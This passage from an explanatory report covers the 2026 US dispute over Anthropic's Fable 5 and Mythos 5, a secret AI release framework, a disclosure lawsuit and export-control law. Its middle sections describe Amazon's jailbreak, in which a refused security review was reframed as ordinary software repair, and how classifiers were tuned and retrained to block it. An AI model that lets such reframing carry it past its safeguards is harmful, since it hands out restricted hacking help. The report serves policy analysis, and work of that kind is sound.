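An October government filing gives more detail by listing records that the government refused to hand over to Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes 28 of these records, counting one letter from the Commerce Department, as emails to AI companies that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy.

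It thus seems that a company submitted a list of customers and officials told it which ones they had cleared. This fits Altman's phrase. It also fits a narrow reading of the White House denial, because officials can clear individual customers without approving the release as a whole. But choosing who receives a model is part of the release decision, and officials evidently took part in that choice. The index does not show whether they rejected anyone, or whether a company ever gave access to a customer they had not cleared, so it is hard to judge how strictly clearance limited access.

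The earliest of the 28 records is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its preview. It may concern GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5, which, according to the complaint, Anthropic could at first restore only for partners that government agencies designated. Either way, officials began clearing customers about five weeks before they completed the framework meant to govern the practice.

### The framework completed in August

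According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The final document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is seven pages long and dated 31 July.

Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. A person familiar with the meeting told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies attended. Fortune reported that those companies agreed to the framework. The White House had said it was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it did not name them or say when they would start using the framework.

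Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see it. A White House official replied that not being classified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Fortune relayed reports suggesting that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's page on the case, also describes a framework for models whose code is not public. If these accounts are right, the framework leaves out models with downloadable weights, for which a check before release matters most.

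If the most capable American models are closed, officials may have excluded downloadable models so they could start with the ones that worry them most. The exclusion could become a serious gap once a downloadable model matches the closed ones in hacking ability. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview. They and smaller companies fear that the framework will favour the large firms that have seen it.

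In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needed these to write its own rules for frontier AI. Semafor reported that pressure for publication had grown after the Hugging Face intrusion and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

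### The lawsuit for disclosure

Protect Democracy had already sued for records it requested from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It filed the suit on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington against the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department's BIS and the Treasury. Protect Democracy (2026) proposed a court order requiring the agencies to finish their search by 15 September and release all non-exempt records by the end of the month.

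The group asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. It argued in its complaint that courts cannot review action they cannot identify, and that companies cannot find out why officials excluded them.

It also used the Hugging Face intrusion to show how secrecy could hamper safety work. OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed reports within about six weeks of it, but evaluators working to prevent another intrusion could not know whether the government's framework tested for the same failure. They might duplicate federal tests or develop safeguards that conflicted with undisclosed requirements.

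In September the parties reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the same executive order
- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records on the legal authority for both programmes

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement. In its letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records (60 pages), which were the framework, a 24 May draft of the executive order, and the 28 records on partners. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

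The government gave several grounds for withholding the framework, including national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal deliberations. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified all or part of it since. In the documents it reviewed for its 6 November article, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

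The government also gave little explanation of its legal authority. It cited only the draft order of 24 May, written three days after Trump had abandoned the earlier version. According to the index, the draft includes a discussion of authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. A programme that companies are free to refuse may need little authority beyond their consent, but if officials can in practice stop a customer from receiving a model, they need to explain their authority more fully.

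### Models released since September

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, seems to be the kind of model the framework was made for. It is closed, it was among the most capable models of its time, and OpenAI had rated its cyber capabilities Critical. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, also fits that description. But there seems to be no public record that either model went through the framework.

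The index of withheld records is the closest evidence. Its latest email or letter on trusted partners dates from 17 September, two weeks after Astra's launch, so officials were still clearing customers for early access to some model after the framework was complete. But the index does not name the model. The government also compiled the index before GPT-6 Cyber came out, so it cannot show what happened with that release.

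OpenAI first offered both models to selected customers, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether the company or the government chose them. OpenAI's own safety framework gave it reasons for a staged release, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview before any federal scheme existed.

### The position in December

By early December there was still no sign that the administration had published the framework. In October, Conner had listed some of the open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

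Officials had meanwhile taken part in another kind of disclosure when, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which all also have roles under section 3, issued a joint statement about research by AI companies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that several companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, and that technology companies supported the call. The agencies thus helped present the companies' findings to the public, but it is unclear whether they also influenced which technical details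 the companies published.

On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord and repeated this assessment. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. None of these steps involves government testing of a model before release.

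## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the only known US government order to have taken a frontier model off the market after its release. The order barred only foreign nationals from the two models, but Anthropic suspended both for all customers.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both differ from April's Mythos Preview, although press reports and law-firm notes often call both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview "Mythos". The order covered only the two June models, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

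### Testing and mistrust before the launch

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had outsiders try to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and several private organisations among the testers. They and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours on the work. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities at once.

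It is less clear whether the government agreed to the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the planned date several times and they had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who went further, saying the government had approved the release. Both statements come from Anthropic's side.

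Security officials had meanwhile begun to mistrust Anthropic over the earlier Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied that there was any basis for linking it with China.

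The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials already wanted the controls, and the jailbreak gave them an opportunity to impose them.

### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

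Accounts differ on how this conversation came about. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject, and that the officials had encouraged him to speak to Bessent. He also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. But a person cited in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Amazon has declined to give details. Its role puzzled many observers because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios.

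White House officials asked the NSA to help review the findings. The agency said it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday, 12 June, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to decide on a response and then contacted Anthropic.

The two sides describe the following hours differently. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government to fix the problem. Over three calls, Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but did not promise to withdraw anything. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".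 Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

People close to Anthropic deny that the government offered a choice. One told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". Another told Cai and Haslett that officials had never begged or even asked Anthropic to work with them. Amodei evidently spoke with officials during the more than four hours between the 1 p.m. call and the written order. Officials may have seen those conversations as a chance for Anthropic to cooperate while the company took them as an ultimatum, which would explain why the accounts differ.

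If the 90-minute deadline came in the 1 p.m. call, it expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. In that case, Anthropic let the spoken deadline pass. It obeyed the written order within five hours, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Later reports often link the deadline to the letter instead of the call.

The order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". According to Reuters, which saw a copy, he cited a risk that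 military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

Lutnick relied on export-control law that the department had never applied to an AI model in this way, and a customer, Legion LegalTech, soon challenged the order in court (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). President Trump had personally approved the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

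### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because under the rule on deemed exports, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

Business customers made the task even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into internal tools, autonomous agents and products for their own customers. Anthropic then receives requests from software, and the foreign national who uses the answer may be several steps away. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

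The order took effect immediately and any mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. With months to prepare, it might have been able to introduce nationality checks instead. Americans were still legally allowed to use the models, but the order led to the complete shutdown that officials had reportedly demanded by phone that afternoon.

### The dispute over the danger

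Officials and Anthropic were partly addressing different questions. The NSA's finding concerned whether someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic mainly argued that an attacker would gain little by doing so.

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software vulnerabilities, gives the fullest outside description of Amazon's test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown her the research paper privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but it did related work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary software repair. They then turned that work into test scripts in several manual steps. As Moussouris describes it, the test did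 not show Fable 5 finding unknown flaws in real software.

After the order, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Its less capable Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This supports the claim that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself. They also covered only Amazon's tasks, so the technique might have yielded more on harder targets.

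Anthropic also argued that the bypass was minor. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. According to the company, Amazon's technique reached only into this safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work, not the advanced hacking abilities that the classifiers mainly existed to block. Anthropic warned that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would essentially halt all new frontier model releases.

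One official answered the comparison with other models by telling Axios that the administration did not consider them national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. By that reasoning, a small gap in the safeguards would matter more in Fable 5 than in a less capable model. Anthropic's own warnings gave this argument some force. Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the company's technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he would not take the model down, according to Cai and Haslett. People familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

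Moussouris, an outside expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, thought the order misguided. She argued that Amazon had not found a real bypass, because defenders must be able to ask a model to repair code and test the repair. Removing that ability, in her view, would make the model worse at defence. But her description also partly supports the officials. Fable 5 refused one form of the request and then helped with another, so its safeguards had not enforced the limit that Anthropic had set.

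### The security specialists' letter

In an open letter on Sunday, 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. According to SC Media, the letter was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* put the number at more than a hundred. The signatories included executives from Adobe, Zoom, Nvidia and Google.

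The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many signatories regularly used other models for the same work. They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

The letter is strong evidence that professional defenders valued these models. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The claim that the models were not uniquely good also fits poorly with Anthropic's statement two weeks later that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. Anthropic's narrower argument, that Amazon's technique had not reached those abilities, is consistent with that statement.

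### The talks and the partial return of Mythos 5

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington by Sunday. On Monday, they met at the Commerce Department with CAISI researchers and staff from Cairncross's office, and Lutnick dialled in from the G7 summit in France. The talks ended without agreement. A person briefed on the talks told WIRED that the department was willing to let Fable 5 return, but probably only if Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak concerns.

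Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. That condition could have been impossible to meet, because many specialists think that all current models are open to some form of jailbreak and know of no technical fix. Anthropic could realistically agree to a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger, however, and by 18 June Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that included one.

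On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the approved organisations. Their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, could also use the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

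The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, even though the dispute had begun over a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Officials could check a list of organisations, whereas the safety of a product on general sale depended much more on its safeguards.

### The new classifier and the settlement

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company said that the few answers that still got through might not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

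Anthropic blocked the technique, but its new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, and she was at least partly right.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic reported that the center's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to an independent test in the case, but Anthropic gave no figures from it, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department ordered an emergency shutdown, unless officials believed that even one gap was unacceptable.

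On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter named three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic said it planned to give the government earlier and wider access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also planned to share information on serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

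Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. With such a scale in place on 12 June, the two sides could have debated the technique's score instead of how alarming the word "jailbreak" was.

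Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls. The letter, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), allows Commerce to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not return to all its former users at once, although Lutnick had announced that the two models no longer needed export licences. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Officials therefore kept some say over who received Mythos 5 after the formal restriction ended.

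### Undisclosed facts

Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the research paper or the NSA's assessment of it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency only confirmed Amazon's results or found a more dangerous way to use the technique. It is also unknown what the other companies complained about.

It is also unclear who assessed the risk before Lutnick signed the letter. At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for that and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. His reported answers do not establish whether CAISI had examined Amazon's findings before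 12 June.

The standard of proof is also unclear. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what standards, criteria and evidentiary thresholds his department had applied, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Without an answer, other developers cannot judge how serious a jailbreak must be before they face a similar order.

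The reasons for lifting the controls are only partly public. Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated the remaining risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, and that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic's exact commitments are also undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell what would breach them.

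## Whether export-control law reaches access to an AI model

The Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 off the market under a law that mainly covers goods, software and technical information leaving the country. Anthropic's customers received answers to their requests, not a copy of the model. When Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June 2026, no court had decided whether providing this kind of access counts as an export.

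### The law behind the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president and the Secretary of Commerce restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. It covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

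The details are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. BIS can put an item on its control list, and exporters then need a licence to send it to certain countries. BIS can also restrict unlisted items that might reach a dangerous user or serve a dangerous purpose. In June no entry on the list covered AI model weights. The Biden administration had created such an entry in its AI Diffusion Rule, but Commerce dropped that rule in May 2025.

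Under BIS's *Export*, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States in any manner. The deemed-export rule covers only "technology" and source code that a company releases to a foreign person inside the country. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

An "is informed" letter usually has a narrow target. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment, requiring licences for sales to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

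Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies, and 15 C.F.R. 744.22, on military intelligence. Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so Commerce can rely on them only if using a model counts as one of these.

### Remote use as an export

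Commerce's strongest case concerned Anthropic's own foreign employees. A model's weights are technology, and an employee who can open or copy them has probably received that technology. However, the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. If a court treated weights as object code, giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would not be an export. The dropped Biden rule had not permanently settled whether weights are technology or object code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, they are more likely to be technology.

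Ordinary users are much harder to fit into the definition because they never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce nevertheless seems to have equated access with export. When it eased the order on 26 June, it wrote in a letter that trusted partners could "access" Mythos 5 and that "a license will no longer be required to export" it to them, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

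Commerce could defend this view by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way, so a user may be able to obtain something valuable without seeing the weights. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be odd to treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release in one case but not the other.

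Commerce might also rely on a rule about "access information", such as passwords. Under the text reproduced in BIS's *Reexport*, anyone who causes a release of technology or software through such information needs the same authorisation as for an export. A customer's login might count as access information, but it only lets the customer use the model, so Commerce would still have to show that this use releases the technology.

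A better argument is that the model's answers can be exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including some cyberattack tools. If Fable 5 gives a user abroad working instructions for such a tool, Anthropic has sent that information out of the country. This argument avoids the problem with the weights because the user plainly receives the answer.

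However, the order covered the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so to justify banning them all, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Amazon's jailbreak is evidence for that, but the known results involved flaws that other available models could also find.

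Congress has also acted as if existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. The government could reply that the bill only clarified a power it already had. Even so, remote use is the weakest part of the legal case for the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an expansion from transfers of technology to "mere usage".

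### Interim controls on emerging technologies

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* supports the use of a letter in principle. The Secretary may impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Commerce did not need to publish a regulation each time. The section also suits technology too new to be on the control list.

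But the Secretary may use this power only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires a regular process in which Commerce works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and other agencies. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, whether controls would limit its spread, and how controls would affect its development in the United States. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

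Commerce could not use section 4817 for Fable 5, however dangerous the model was, unless the agencies had identified frontier models through the required process. Commerce's best reply may be that it had already asked the public about AI in November 2018, when BIS invited comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning. But BIS was asking how to identify such technologies, and the list only gave examples.

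Section 4817 also requires the Secretary of Commerce, in setting the level of control, to consider which countries already face restrictions and who might use the technology. A rule that treats Canadians, Germans and Chinese military officers alike is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The section also excludes anything exempt under 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), including "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay says the EAR lacks this limit, which is true of the regulations in general but not of controls under section 4817. A court applying the exclusion would have to decide whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

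### Military intelligence and all foreign nationals

Commerce could more easily show that section 744.22 allows it to send a letter. BIS introduced these controls in 2021 through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. The current text, in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets it impose a licence requirement by individual notice for "any item subject to the EAR". TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the customer Legion LegalTech argues in a lawsuit that no control classification covers cloud-hosted models. Section 744.22 weakens that argument because it does not require the item to be on the control list.

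BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries or be used for its purposes. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Military intelligence here means the armed services' intelligence and reconnaissance organisations, such as Russia's GRU. The use must also concern military or similarly controlled equipment, for example its development or repair.

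The government can argue that anyone could open an account through a front company in a friendly country. Customs officers cannot check where an online service's answers end up, and the regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales. If Anthropic could not tell an intelligence officer from a Canadian programmer, a broad requirement might have seemed the only workable one.

On the other hand, BIS may require licences only for "specific exports". The letter named one exporter and two models, but it covered nearly eight billion possible recipients. It also did not identify the military-intelligence uses the models served. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, which Anthropic would have had to overcome even for a programmer in Toronto, even though the regulation does not treat Canada as a country of concern.

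If a court accepted that remote use was an export, section 744.22 could probably support restrictions on suspicious accounts or on users in the listed countries. The case for extending those restrictions to all foreign nationals is much weaker. Commerce might avoid having to classify remote use as an export by relying on other rules in the 2021 package, which restrict certain activities of American persons even if no item is subject to the regulations. Those rules can cover services, but they too require a connection with specified military, weapons or intelligence activities.

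### The exclusion for published software

Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from the regulations. To qualify, they must be available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on a public website. The Harvard essay considers this exclusion a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the regulations, since people around the world could use Fable 5.

The exclusion for published technology fits Fable 5 poorly because Anthropic sold access to the model and kept the software. Anthropic could also hardly argue both that customers never received the model and that it had published the model to them. But the more firmly Commerce insists that a subscription hands over the technology, the more Fable 5's general sale looks like publication. Even so, Anthropic would probably lose the argument that it published the model, because it restricted what customers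 could do with the service. Mythos 5 was plainly unpublished, since only selected partners could use it.

The exclusion much more plausibly covers a model whose weights anyone can download freely. This is awkward for safety policy, because Commerce would find it hardest to control the models that a developer cannot recall. Commerce can narrow the exclusion by regulation. It did so for files used to make 3D-printed guns, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online, as the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) recounts. It made that change through a final rule, after public comment on its proposal. A private letter about one model would be a much weaker basis for the same change. Any attempt to control published weights would also raise First Amendment objections.

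### Why such an order is hard to challenge

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside decisions that are unlawful or poorly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from that review. A company therefore has no APA claim even if it can show that the department misread a regulation or ignored important evidence.

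FedEx ran into this problem after Commerce held it responsible for carrying packages that customers had exported illegally. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx argued before the D.C. Circuit that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The court accepted that it could hear such an *ultra vires* claim, but only against an extreme error, where the agency had plainly broken a clear and mandatory command in the statute. It called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and ruled against FedEx.

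This standard makes the missing identification process under section 4817 a stronger objection to the Fable 5 order than the argument about remote use. Congress wrote the identification requirement into the statute. The remote-use argument depends largely on BIS's own definition of "release", and a judge might see an error there as an ordinary misreading. But the government would answer that section 744.22 independently supported the letter. It could also cite 50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15), which provides for individual notices that a licence is required. That provision authorises the form of the order, but it does not make remote use an export.

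A challenger might do even worse in the Ninth Circuit. In the dispute over 3D-printed guns, that court held that removing APA review made Commerce's actions under the statute effectively unreviewable, because the government had not consented to be sued. One of the three judges dissented. Some courts may still hear constitutional claims. FedEx also brought one, which the trial judge considered and rejected.

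In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that this exposes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to more litigation because it relies on broad terms such as "national security". The ruling may help challengers less than this suggests, because the Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to BIS's export-control decisions. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law about other export rules, warns that the Export Control Reform Act is "not a blank check". A court could agree that the Act has limits and still hesitate to overrule officials on a security risk.

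Judges can react differently to security claims, as the litigation over Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation shows. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a California judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. But a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

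A company that receives an order also has strong reasons to settle. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter, and a court case could have outlasted Fable 5's time as a leading model. It cooperated instead of suing, according to an overview on Mondaq, and both models were free of controls within 18 days. FedEx had also settled with Commerce twice before its lawsuit, for $370,000 and $500,000, and each time gave up its right to challenge the settlement in court. Such settlements leave the department's legal theory untested.

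Anthropic also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it can reliably check this information in future, a similar order might leave Americans' access intact. Anthropic would then have less reason to fight for its foreign customers.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion had less to lose from a dispute with the government. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit, and Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* lists Lutnick among the defendants.

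Legion argued that the directive exceeded the authority granted by ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement. Legion's complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company could not regain the competitive position it lost while the model was unavailable.

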